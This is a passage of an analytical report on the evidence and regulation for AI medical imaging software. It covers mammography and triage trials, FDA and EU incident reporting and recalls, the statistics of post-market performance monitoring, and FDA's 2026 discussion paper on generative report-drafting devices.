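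Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Some of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. The European panel favours the first explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48), though the researchers present that comparison as descriptive. Results from the women's next screening round would help show which explanation is right, because earlier detection should leave fewer cancers to find then.

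The MASAI trial is good evidence that a breast screening programme with two readers can use AI to cut much of the second reading without missing many more cancers. It did not compare AI with a single unaided reader, the usual arrangement in the United States. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* overstated the result by calling the trial the first to show that AI improves the outcomes of patients with breast cancer.

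The evidence also applies to only one version of the software. MASAI used Transpara 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7, but did no better on interval cancers. A hospital buying Transpara today is probably getting software at least as good as version 1.7, but MASAI did not test it.

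### PRAIM: a large study without random assignment

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study that followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. In the study, 119 radiologists used software from Vara, a company that employs some of the study's authors. The software tagged nearly 60% of exams as normal. If a radiologist called an exam normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert prompted the radiologist to look again.

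Radiologists chose for each exam whether to use the AI software, which nearly spoiled the study. They could see the "normal" tags in the worklist beforehand. Some read the tagged exams in Vara's viewer and switched to their usual software for the rest, so the group without AI had a disproportionate share of suspicious exams.

The researchers had to change their analysis. For each exam, they estimated how likely the radiologists were to use the AI viewer, based on who the radiologists were and how the software had tagged the exam. They then gave the most weight to exams where the radiologists were about as likely to use the viewer as not.

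| Cancers found per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| All, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| All, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Invasive, after adjustment | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ, after adjustment | 1.4 | 0.8 |

The adjustment increased the difference from 0.4 to 1.0, in the expected direction. The finding held up in several checks, but more than half of the benefit depends on a statistical model that the team chose after discovering the problem. Over half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, which may never become dangerous, and the increase in invasive cancers could be due to chance. The 2025 paper had no interval cancer results, which would show whether the extra detections prevented anything.

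The safety net gives more direct evidence. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of its 2,233 alerts, leading to 204 cancer diagnoses, 142 of them invasive. The researchers say that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the second radiologist might have caught some. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in exams that the software had tagged as normal.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged exams. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. The calculation matters because Vara obtained its certificate in September 2026 for a similar use. But it assumes that radiologists would read the remaining exams as before, and they might not if they saw only exams the software could not clear. Vara also updated its AI models three times during the study, so the results are an average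 over several versions.

### Faster alerts and slower hospitals

FDA accepted evidence that the stroke triage software ContaCT notified specialists about a scan 51 minutes sooner on average. Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested the same company's product in four Houston hospitals and measured the time until doctors began removing the clot, in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*.

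All four hospitals started without alerts, and the researchers turned the alerts on at one hospital at a time, about six weeks apart. The order was random, except that the academic hospital went last. Hospitals are always trying to speed up stroke care, so a simple before-and-after comparison could make the software appear responsible for improvements that would have happened anyway. Staggering the start dates guards against this error.

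Among 243 treated patients, treatment started 11 minutes sooner with the software (confidence interval 4 to 18 minutes). That is a worthwhile gain, but only about a fifth of the saving that FDA had considered. FDA used an estimate that each minute saved is worth 4.2 days of healthy life, so the benefit would be about seven weeks per patient instead of about seven months. The software also included a messaging system and a phone viewer for the scans, so better communication, rather than the algorithm, may explain some of the 11 minutes.

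The trial found no clear difference in how many patients could live independently after 90 days, but it was far too small to settle the question. The death rate fell from 31% to 13%, a drop that 11 minutes is unlikely to explain. The researchers could not explain it either, though fewer patients in the later group had a blockage in the internal carotid artery, which may account for part of it.

For chest X-rays, a larger trial found no benefit later in the diagnostic pathway. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports on this trial, LungIMPACT, which ran in five English hospital trusts. On randomly chosen days, Qure.ai's qXR software moved abnormal X-rays to the front of the queue. The software was also available on the other days, according to ReachMD's *AI Chest X-Ray Prioritization Did Not Shorten Lung Cancer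 Pathway* (2026), so the trial tested only the change in reading order.

According to University Hospitals Birmingham, the median time to a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34 with prioritisation, but the median time to a CT scan was 53 days in both groups. Among the 558 patients with lung cancer, diagnosis took 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Treatment times and cancer stages were also similar.

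The software did not speed up diagnosis because saving 13 hours shortens a 53-day wait by only 1%, and later delays could absorb even that. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis* quotes the researchers' conclusion that hospitals should not use the software to reorder worklists in this setting. A hospital that could scan suspicious cases the same day might see a different result. The trial did not test whether the software helps radiologists notice cancers.

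A standalone accuracy test could not have distinguished these two cases. In Houston, the alert went to a team that was ready to act, while the English patients joined another queue. *Artificial intelligence to improve the detection and risk stratification* describes a planned study of blood clots in the lungs at one hospital. It will compare the year before adoption with the year after, a design that the Houston team avoided.

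### Should regulators require patient outcomes?

Abulibdeh and colleagues want three stages of evidence: tests on diverse stored data before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and a trial of at least 2,000 patients afterwards that measures outcomes such as deaths and complications. They compare this to the way drugs reach the market.

A single number suits imaging devices badly. In a screening trial of 2,000 women, each group would have about two interval cancers, so it could show nothing. A trial with an 80% chance of confirming a fall like MASAI's, from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, would need:

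women per group ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With *p*₁ at 0.00176 and *p*₂ at 0.00155, the result is about 590,000 women per group, or 11 times the size of MASAI. A trial measuring deaths from breast cancer would have to be larger and last longer. MASAI's interval cancer results appeared more than three years after the last woman joined, by which time a newer version of the software existed. For a program that measures organ volume, even 2,000 patients would be more than necessary.

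Regulators could instead ask for evidence of the software's claimed benefit, one step beyond its output. For triage software, this would be the time to treatment or diagnosis, which both triage trials measured with ordinary hospital records. For software that replaces a reader in screening, it would be the number of interval cancers, with a limit on any increase. Few companies will run such studies voluntarily while they can get clearance and payment without them.

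### Who asks for outcome evidence

Bodies that buy or recommend medical technology have more reason than device regulators to ask what it does for patients, and all of them can find a legally marketed product inadequate. Screening committees decide whether a national programme should change how it reads mammograms. Insurers decide whether to pay, and health technology assessors advise on whether a benefit justifies its cost.

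LungIMPACT, a trial of AI triage for chest X-rays, is a current example. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* notes that the software already had its CE mark. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time* (2023), lists NHS England, which runs the health service in England, among the funders. A likely buyer therefore helped pay to test whether a certified product did what buyers hoped.

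The Houston researchers chose a staggered rollout partly because FDA had already cleared the stroke software and Medicare was paying hospitals extra for it, which made doctors reluctant to withhold it for long. Medicare had granted that payment in recognition of better outcomes before any randomised trial had reported results. An insurer that wants a fair comparison has to request one before it starts paying, or pay only for patients in a study.

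Governments do not always wait for clinical evidence either. The UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* announces funding for AI diagnostic tools across the health service. It quotes the head of a lung cancer charity, who credits the technology with speeding up both X-ray reporting and diagnosis. LungIMPACT confirmed faster reporting but did not find faster diagnosis.

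## Watching devices after sale: incident reports, recalls and performance monitoring

Most imaging products reach hospitals without a trial like LungIMPACT, so many of their problems can be discovered only in use. US and EU law require manufacturers to look for these problems and report them. The US system developed around physical products such as stents and hip implants, whose failures are easier to see than a wrong answer from software.

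### What manufacturers and hospitals must report

According to FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, a manufacturer must report when it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again. EU law covers much the same events, under the name "serious incidents", but Article 87 of the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) sets shorter deadlines.

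| What the manufacturer reports | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 30 calendar days | 10 days |
| Serious injury | 30 calendar days | 10 days if unexpected, otherwise 15 |
| Malfunction that could cause serious harm | 30 calendar days | 15 days |
| Urgent danger to the public | 5 working days | 2 days |
| Correction or removal to reduce a health risk | 10 working days after starting it | Before starting it, unless it is urgent |

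The deadlines in the first four rows run from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the event. The American deadline in the last row comes from eCFR's *Reports of corrections and removals*. In a software recall, the manufacturer usually issues a corrected version or warns users, and the hospital often keeps the product.

American hospitals have 10 working days to report a device-related death to FDA and the manufacturer, or a device-related serious injury to the manufacturer. They don't have to report malfunctions. For example, if radiologists notice that their software keeps missing small bleeds but catch each one themselves, the hospital doesn't have to report the problem.

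EU law also requires manufacturers to actively look for problems. Each manufacturer needs a surveillance plan that states what data it will collect and what results will lead it to act. It must also keep gathering clinical evidence on the device, which is called clinical follow-up, or justify not doing so. For instance, the maker of ChestLink could have radiologists reread a sample of the software's automatic reports and check whether any of those patients were later found to have lung cancer.

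Trend reporting is the European duty that best suits imaging software. The manufacturer must tell the authorities about a statistically significant rise in non-serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefits and risks. A rise in false alarms could qualify even if no single alarm did serious harm. But the manufacturer can only count incidents that someone has recognised, and it defines in its own monitoring plan what counts as a significant rise.

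The manufacturer summarises its findings in a periodic safety update report, every year for Class IIb and III devices and at least every two years for Class IIa. The Commission's December 2025 proposal would relax this to every two years for the higher classes and "when necessary" for Class IIa, according to Gleiss Lutz. Baker McKenzie (2025) adds that the higher classes would still need an update after the first year. Manufacturers would also get 30 days instead of 15 to report serious incidents that involve no death, no serious deterioration in health and no threat to public health. The full Parliament was due to vote on the reform in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

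Less frequent reports would save work on products that rarely change, but for software with several releases a year, a report every two years could mostly describe versions hospitals have already replaced.

### Why a missed cancer rarely becomes a report

Suppose screening software scores a mammogram as normal, the radiologist agrees, and the woman finds a lump 14 months later. The new doctors treating her cancer, perhaps at another hospital, have no reason to check what the software did. If they did check, they would find that it ran normally but gave a wrong answer. Software with a sensitivity of 90% misses one cancer in ten even when it performs as labeled, so this miss alone doesn't show that the software is faulty.

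*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether FDA's reporting system can find this kind of fault. It gives the example of a model that puts a patient's chance of disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, nobody can call that a malfunction, because the model allowed a 20% chance of it. If the model gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly wrong, but no report about a single patient would reveal the fault.

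They also describe triage software that doctors find useless and ignore. The doctors lose nothing by ignoring it and have no reason to report it, so the manufacturer and the FDA never hear that it doesn't work.

### What FDA's database of incidents contains

Babic and colleagues examined incident reports in MAUDE, FDA's public database, for AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023. They found 943 reports, of which 91% described malfunctions. Two products that do not read medical images accounted for 63% of the reports: a laboratory instrument that identifies microbes (319) and a home blood glucose monitor (275).

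The paper gives an even higher concentration, with over 98% of reports coming from fewer than five devices, but this is impossible given its own table. The four product codes with the most reports total 776, or 82%, and four devices can't have more reports than the four largest codes.

Triage software of ContaCT's type had two incident reports, and the product codes for QuantX, OsteoDetect and IDx-DR had none. These products must have made serious mistakes. ContaCT missed about one blockage in eight in its own test, and a missed blockage can leave a patient disabled. Clinicians either didn't notice the software's mistakes or didn't think of them as incidents to report.

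The existing reports are often poor. None gave the location of the event, and 32% lacked the date, compared with 22% for devices in general. Both reports filed as deaths concerned users of the glucose monitor, and in both cases the text shows no sign that the device was to blame. One injury report involved a patient whom HeartFlow's heart analysis had wrongly cleared. The mistake was discovered only after the patient developed severe chest pain and had another scan. The company traced it to a human analyst rather than the software.

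No one can calculate a failure rate from these counts either, because the database doesn't record how often hospitals use each product. Babic and colleagues point out that the two companies with the most reports may simply be the most diligent about filing them.

One proposal is for manufacturers to report every quarter on significant changes to their training data and to the conditions in which customers use the product. Manufacturers would also check whether similar patients get similar results. These measures would suit imaging software better than injury reports do, but a manufacturer can report only the changes it knows about, and a hospital may not tell the manufacturer when it buys a new scanner.

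### Recalls and missing validation

Two studies have tested whether devices with weaker evidence are recalled more often. One of them, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), matched 950 AI devices to FDA's recall records in November 2024 and found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices (6.3%). Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors. Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared through 510(k).

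Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, the clearance date and the medical specialty. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the recall odds of devices from private companies. The researchers suggest that investors may push public companies to launch too early.

The study by Ren and colleagues, which covered 903 devices, suggests another explanation. Of those devices, 43 were recalled. The recall rate was 7.8% among devices whose summaries said there was no clinical study and 2.6% among those with one. But it was also 12.1% for products that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% for software alone. A scanner with an AI feature has many more parts that can fail, and its maker may have had no reason to run a clinical study.

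Once Ren's team adjusted for hardware and other features, the link between evidence and recalls became much weaker. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had 1.39 times the rate of recall, but the interval, 0.84 to 3.52, includes 1, or no difference. Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for hardware, which may explain part of their result on validation. It may also explain part of their result on public companies, if those companies sell more scanners.

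Both studies relied on public summaries, so they could count a device with an unpublished study as having none. Lee and colleagues also left out software updates that the manufacturer hadn't labelled as recalls, and devices cleared after 2022 had had little time to accumulate recalls. Recall rates are also a poor measure of how often software gives wrong answers, because a recall requires someone to notice the fault.

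Many of these faults seem to have come to light by means other than incident reports. Of the 43 recalled devices in Ren's study, 22 had no matching report in MAUDE and no matching safety notice from the 18 European countries searched. The search relied on company and product names, so it could have missed some reports or notices. Still, manufacturers probably found many of the faults through their own testing or through complaints that never reached the public databases.

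### The stroke software letter

FDA sometimes learns about a problem that no injury report describes. It cleared triage software for blocked brain arteries on the understanding that a radiologist would still read every scan. FDA's letter to health care providers, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (April 2022), said that information from real-world use suggested they might not know this. It warned that using the software for diagnosis could lead to misdiagnosis, injury or death.

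FDA also reminded doctors that the software may not have been designed to check every artery in the brain. A patient could therefore have a blockage even when there is no alert, either because the software missed it or because it is in an artery the software doesn't check.

An FDA-funded study in 2023 supported both concerns. Researchers tested two cleared products on patients from two American medical centres, according to the American College of Radiology (2023), whose members took part in the study. Sensitivity was similar to the manufacturers' reported figures in the largest arteries but lower in smaller branches. The software couldn't interpret quite a few of the scans.

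Delivering results quickly justified clearing the software, but it also made misuse easier. Manufacturers supplied phone apps that sent the output straight to the doctors deciding on treatment, with little or no warning that it was for triage only. When no radiologist was available to read the scan at once, those doctors had the software's result but no expert reading to compare it with.

FDA had foreseen this misuse when it authorised ContaCT in 2018. Four years later it issued a reminder letter and worked with manufacturers to inform their customers. The letter gives no number of patients harmed. A reminder does little to prevent misuse that the app makes convenient. FDA would have addressed the cause more directly by requiring manufacturers to put a warning on the alert itself and to measure how often doctors act before a radiologist has read the scan.

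### Three ways to monitor a model

Performance monitoring means checking a model's behaviour across many patients instead of waiting for someone to report a single case. A hospital can track the model's inputs, its outputs, or how often those outputs are correct.

Input drift is a change in the images a model receives or in the patients they come from. A hospital might track the make of scanner, the brightness of the images and the patients' ages, and compare them with earlier months or with the manufacturer's test set. It can do this without diagnoses and can spot a change within days, but it can't tell from these comparisons whether the change affects accuracy.

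Output drift is a change in the model's results, such as the share of exams it flags. In the earlier example of a scanner that raises every score by 5 points, specificity falls from 90% to 82%. If 5% of patients have the disease, the number of X-rays the software flags in every 500 rises from about 70 to about 108. Chance alone would rarely move the count by more than 16, so the hospital could notice the problem after 500 X-rays without knowing any of the diagnoses.

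The same method fails badly in screening. If software with 90% specificity is used in a population where 0.5% have cancer, and its sensitivity drops from 90% to 85%, the number of flags per 100,000 exams falls from 10,400 to 10,375. Ordinary variation is several times larger than that, so the additional missed cancers would not show up in the count.

Watching inputs and outputs can also miss concept drift, in which the same image comes to mean something different, as hazy lungs did during the pandemic. The only direct check is the third kind of monitoring, which compares the model's results with patients' eventual diagnoses.

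### How long it takes to notice a fall in sensitivity

Suppose a hospital wants to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of patients with the disease that it needs is:

true cases = [1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)]² / (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 250

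The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80% targets. With 250 cancers, a model that still works should find about 225, and the hospital would raise the alarm if it found 217 or fewer. If sensitivity has dropped to 85%, the model will find about 212 on average, and the hospital will raise the alarm roughly four times in five.

The number of exams needed depends on how common the disease is.

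| Fall in sensitivity | True cases needed | Exams if 0.5% have the disease | Exams if 10% have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | about 70 | 14,000 | 700 |
| 90% to 85% | about 250 | 50,000 | 2,500 |
| 90% to 88% | about 1,500 | 300,000 | 15,000 |

A clinic that screens 10,000 women a year would need five years of exams to detect the five-point fall in sensitivity, and would then have to wait for the last interval cancers to appear. Over those 50,000 exams, the worse model would have missed 12 or 13 more cancers than the original. A hospital checking scans for bleeding in the brain could detect the same fall in weeks, because perhaps one scan in ten is positive and the answer is available the same day.

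Twenty clinics that pooled their data could reach 50,000 exams in three months. Pooling works well if a faulty update has affected all of them. But if sensitivity has fallen at only one clinic because of its new scanner, the pooled figure drops by a quarter of a percentage point, which is too little for anyone to notice.

The calculation also assumes a single test. A hospital that ran a separate 5% test every month would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) describes a proposal to borrow statistical process control from factories. The hospital sets limits for normal variation in advance and investigates when a measurement crosses them. With wider limits, it gets fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect real problems.

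### FDA asks how monitoring works in practice

In September 2025, FDA asked hospitals, companies and the public how they measure the performance of AI devices in use. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges that companies mostly test these devices on stored data or fixed benchmarks, which are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". FDA asked about methods already used at scale, including what triggers a closer look, how hospitals respond when performance declines and what barriers they face.

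The request was for discussion only and proposed no rules. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. Four months later, the agency cited the limits of monitoring when it refused Harrison.ai's petition.

The American College of Radiology launched its own registry, Assess-AI, in November 2024. Participating hospitals submit the imaging software's results, details of the scan and the patient, and the text of the radiologist's report, with identifying information removed. According to the college's *Assess-AI FAQs*, a language model reads each report and extracts the answer to a simple question, such as whether the radiologist found bleeding in the skull. The registry compares that answer with the software's result and shows each hospital its rate of agreement alongside the national rate and the rates at similar hospitals.

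Membership in the registry costs between $1,500 and $12,500 depending on the hospital's size, plus a $500 joining fee, which is cheap compared with paying radiologists to recheck cases. By May 2026 the registry covered 12 uses, including bleeding, collapsed lungs, blood clots and breast density, but not breast cancer detection (American College of Radiology, 2026). The registry relies on the radiologist's report for the same exam, so a cancer that both the radiologist and the software miss would count as agreement.

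Agreement can also be too high because the radiologist saw the software's result before writing the report. Even a small error rate in the language model can make the imaging software look much less sensitive than it is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scans show bleeding, and the software flags 90 of them and 5% of the rest. The language model reads every report of bleeding correctly but wrongly finds bleeding in 2% of the other 900 reports. That adds 18 false cases, of which the software flags about one. The software's sensitivity then appears to be 91 out of 118, or 77%, when it is really 90%.

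If this error were constant, a hospital could still track changes over time. But if the share of scans with bleeding fell from 10% to 5%, apparent sensitivity would drop to 67% even though the software had not changed.

*A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) suggests that errors of this kind were a concern with earlier models. Nine language models read the conclusions of reports on 29,766 head CT scans, and the best two, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o, reached an AUC of only 0.78. Both date from 2024, and current models may well do better. A registry can test this by having radiologists check a sample of the labels, and should repeat the check whenever it changes the language model.

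### Who would do the work

Regulators can learn things from monitoring that they can't learn from tests before sale. No reader study could have shown that stroke doctors would act on a phone alert before a radiologist had read the scan. The old mammography software passed its tests but then performed worse than hoped in clinics. Some people therefore want regulators to accept less evidence before sale in return for more afterwards, an idea that has gained support with generative AI.

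Hospitals are poorly placed to do their share of this monitoring. Chow and colleagues interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States between April and June 2024, and ten were not monitoring their AI, mostly because their projects were still at an early stage. Those who had evaluated a product usually compared its results with old reports by hand. One said of this kind of work, "I had to do it voluntarily without getting paid".

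Monitoring also faced obstacles besides cost. Some radiologists never pressed the button for recording whether they agreed with the software, and others pressed it mainly when the software was wrong. Records of patients' ethnicity were often too incomplete to check for bias, and privacy rules could stop a manufacturer from seeing the data it needed. One radiologist reported that the vendor had offered no suggestions for monitoring and no way to send feedback.

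The interviews are more than two years old and the sample is very small. But the researchers chose people interested in AI, so ordinary departments were probably doing less. In an earlier survey cited by Chow and colleagues, 58% of 185 respondents said they did not compare the software's accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis.

Guidance has since improved. In May 2026 the American College of Radiology and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine adopted a practice parameter, a professional standard for departments that use AI. It advises them to keep a list of every AI product and version, test each one locally before use, watch for drift, and decide in advance what result would make them switch a product off. Deciding in advance is useful because the decision is harder once staff depend on the software. But the standard does not provide extra staff, and a small hospital may see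 too few cases to apply it well.

Limited staffing is a strong argument against making each hospital responsible for measuring accuracy, but a weaker one against monitoring that manufacturers pay for and registries carry out. Regulators could reasonably require such monitoring now for software that detects bleeding, fractures and collapsed lungs, because the correct diagnosis is known quickly. Monitoring cancer screening software requires linking its results to cancer registries, which national programmes can do far more easily than a single hospital. Even a well-run scheme would need tens of thousands of screening exams to detect a modest loss of sensitivity, so monitoring can't replace a sound test before sale.

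## From 2024: device regulators meet generative and foundation models

A sound premarket test is harder to design for software that writes prose. Generative AI produces new content, such as text, instead of choosing from a fixed set of answers. Its most ambitious use in radiology is drafting a whole report. Given a chest X-ray, the software writes several sentences about the heart, lungs, bones and any tubes, and a radiologist corrects and signs the draft.

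### What makes a written report hard to score

For example, a model might draft this chest X-ray report: "The heart is enlarged. There is a little fluid at the base of the left lung, more than on the previous X-ray. No collapsed lung." The fluid could be on the right. There might be no previous X-ray, in which case the model has hallucinated, or made up, the comparison. The worst error might be leaving out a small tumour.

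Two good radiologists can describe the same X-ray differently. One might call the heart size borderline, and the other might not mention it. Testers therefore have no single correct report to compare a model's report with. Counting matching words is a poor way to measure accuracy, because deleting the word "No" can reverse a finding while leaving every other word the same.

Testers can instead turn each draft into a list of findings and measure sensitivity and specificity for each. But a report covers many conditions, and small error rates add up. If a draft makes 30 independent statements and each has a 98% chance of being right:

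chance of at least one error = 1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

Many of those errors would be trivial, so somebody has to decide which ones matter. Rare conditions are also a problem, because FDA told Harrison.ai that each condition needs its own test images. For a condition present in one X-ray in 1,000, a company would have to search about 100,000 X-rays to find 100 cases.

A model can also produce different drafts from the same image. If it mentions a tumour in nine runs out of ten, a test with one run per image will usually record a success, although the next run might leave the tumour out.

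Many generative products run on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. Another company may own and update that model, so the company selling the product may not control it. In a slide presentation on generative devices, FDA staff listed this among the scientific challenges, along with the difficulty of defining an intended use when inputs and outputs are open-ended.

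### Foundation models that only flag fixed findings

Some products use a foundation model to look for a fixed list of findings rather than to generate text. FDA has cleared such products from the imaging company Aidoc since 2025, and it cleared a chest X-ray product of this kind in September 2026. They produce the same kind of flag that ContaCT produces for strokes, so the older tests still work. Testers can measure sensitivity and specificity for each finding without knowing how the developer trained the network.

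A foundation model's training data is so large that it may include the images in a public test set, which would make the model's score on that set too high. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) recommends testing on newly collected data for this reason.

FDA does not appear to have cleared any product that drafts a full report from an image. In November 2026, Harrison.ai received a Breakthrough designation for report drafting, which gives the company closer contact with FDA and priority in review, but it still has to show that its product is safe and effective. In March, FDA gave the same designation to RecovryAI for a generative application that patients use directly, according to the Congressional Research Service.

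Sources disagree on whether FDA has authorised any generative device. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2026 that it apparently had not. Innolitics points to UpDoc, which FDA cleared on 23 December 2025, but explains that its language model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol determines the treatment advice. The two sources could both be right, depending on whether such a device counts as generative. Neither describes a precedent for a model that writes its own description of an X-ray.

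Hospitals may already use drafting tools that the FDA never reviewed, because the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against some software that works only from the radiologist's own findings.

European device law has no separate route for generative products. Under Rule 11, software that drafts findings from an image would be in Class IIa or higher and need assessment by a notified body. ChestLink already issues reports in Europe, but only for X-rays it classifies as normal, so it never has to describe a disease. It is hard to tell whether any company has a CE mark for drafting full reports, because the EU has no official list of AI devices like the FDA's and notified bodies' assessments are usually confidential.

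### The advisers meet in November 2024

FDA consulted outside advisers on generative AI-enabled devices at the first meeting of its Digital Health Advisory Committee, on 20 and 21 November 2024. According to FDA's minutes of the first day, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), the committee discussed testing before sale, risk management and monitoring after sale.

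The American College of Radiology used a draft radiology report as an example in its testimony. It wanted companies to compare generated text with a reference standard validated by experts, measure how often the model hallucinates in real clinical conditions, and check whether similar cases get consistent results. It also wanted the safeguards to depend on whether a qualified user could catch a mistake before it affected a patient.

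According to FDA's minutes of the second day, the radiologist Keith Dreyer warned that his field had long used AI without an adequate way of monitoring it. A committee member asked what FDA should do about a device that works well at some hospitals and badly at others. This problem predates generative AI, but generative AI makes local differences harder to find because a hospital has to read the drafts to discover them.

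Panel members disagreed about who should be accountable for these devices. Some thought responsibility might lie with manufacturers or health systems, and some questioned whether FDA should be involved at all, since it does not regulate the practice of medicine. RAPS quotes Peter Elkin of the University at Buffalo, who said local governance was probably more important than national rules.

Organisations were still divided two months later. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that the manufacturers' association AdvaMed considered FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market.

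### FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. FDA states on its page for the paper that the document is neither draft nor final guidance. In the paper, FDA proposes no policy change, does not say what evidence it will expect in future applications, and leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what it discusses.

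FDA would evaluate the finished product, set up the way customers will use it, rather than the foundation model alone. The law firm WSGR explains that a good score for the foundation model would not be enough, because the device maker's instructions to the model, the documents it can look up, its safeguards and the user interface all affect the result. Two drafting products built on the same model could therefore differ greatly in safety.

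### Two axes of risk

FDA suggests judging each function by how independently it acts and by how much harm a wrong output could do. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives examples for the four levels of independence.

| Position | FDA's example |
|---|---|
| Gives information without directing action | A risk score for future heart disease |
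| Gives information that directs action | A strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care |
| Acts under a professional's supervision | Assigning a diagnosis or starting a set of orders that a clinician oversees |
| Acts alone | Prescribing a medicine without supervision |

The second axis runs from limited to severe consequences. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks lower on it than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even if software does both without supervision.

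Statements in a single draft report could carry different levels of risk. "There is a shadow in the right lung" is information, while "Recommend a CT scan within a week" directs action. "Pneumonia" arguably assigns a diagnosis, which FDA treats as an action. The consequences of an error also vary widely, from missing an old rib fracture to missing a collapsed lung. The company could rate the whole product by its riskiest sentence or limit what the model may write.

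FDA is also considering a higher risk rating when the reader is a patient or a generalist who cannot easily check the output. A radiologist can check a draft against the X-ray on screen, but a family doctor reading the same text without the image mostly cannot. FDA would disregard a disclaimer such as "talk to your doctor" if the rest of the output tells a patient what to do. By the same reasoning, the label "for review by a radiologist" should count for little if the product's design encourages radiologists to sign drafts unread.

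Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the grid with the established international standard for device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA has not attached a level of evidence to any part of the grid or connected the grid to Classes I, II and III. A company that places its product on the grid therefore still does not know what FDA would require.

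### Ten things to test

The tests follow the way doctors qualify. Medical schools cannot test a student on every possible patient, so they test a range of skills and then supervise the student in practice. FDA would similarly begin with benchmarking, meaning large numbers of standard tests away from patients. Innolitics lists ten elements, and a company would use those that fit its device. The right-hand column applies them to a hypothetical drafting product.

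| Element | What a drafting product would have to do |
|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Put a collapsed lung first, without marking too many normal X-rays urgent |
| Staying within scope | Reject a child's X-ray if the product is for adults, but not reject suitable images |
| Expressing uncertainty | Make clear when a shadow could be either infection or fluid |
| Clinical knowledge | Base follow-up advice on current guidelines |
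| Gathering and analysing information | Keep looking after the first abnormality |
| Measurement | Measure a nodule correctly and reject an impossible size |
| Communication | Use wording that the referring doctor understands and that does not discourage checking |
| Robustness | Report the same findings when the same image is run again |
| Subgroup performance | Work equally well for different groups of patients |
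| Agentic skills, if it can use other software | Notice if it has fetched another patient's earlier scan |

The company would set its methods and pass marks in advance, and the experts who score the outputs would be independent of the device company and the model's developer. FDA says it would require the same independence of a language model acting as an expert. Innolitics welcomes the option of using a language model, because people could score 1,000 reports and use them to prepare a model that scores the rest.

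Using a language model to judge another model's output would make large tests practical, but the judge may miss the same errors as the model it is judging. If both tend to overlook the phrase "no previous examination", the judge will pass an invented comparison with an earlier scan. Radiologists would need to check a random sample of the judge's decisions, including decisions to pass.

WSGR reports that FDA also asks whether outside organisations could hold secret test sets. This would limit repeated testing on the same images and make them less likely to end up in a foundation model's training data.

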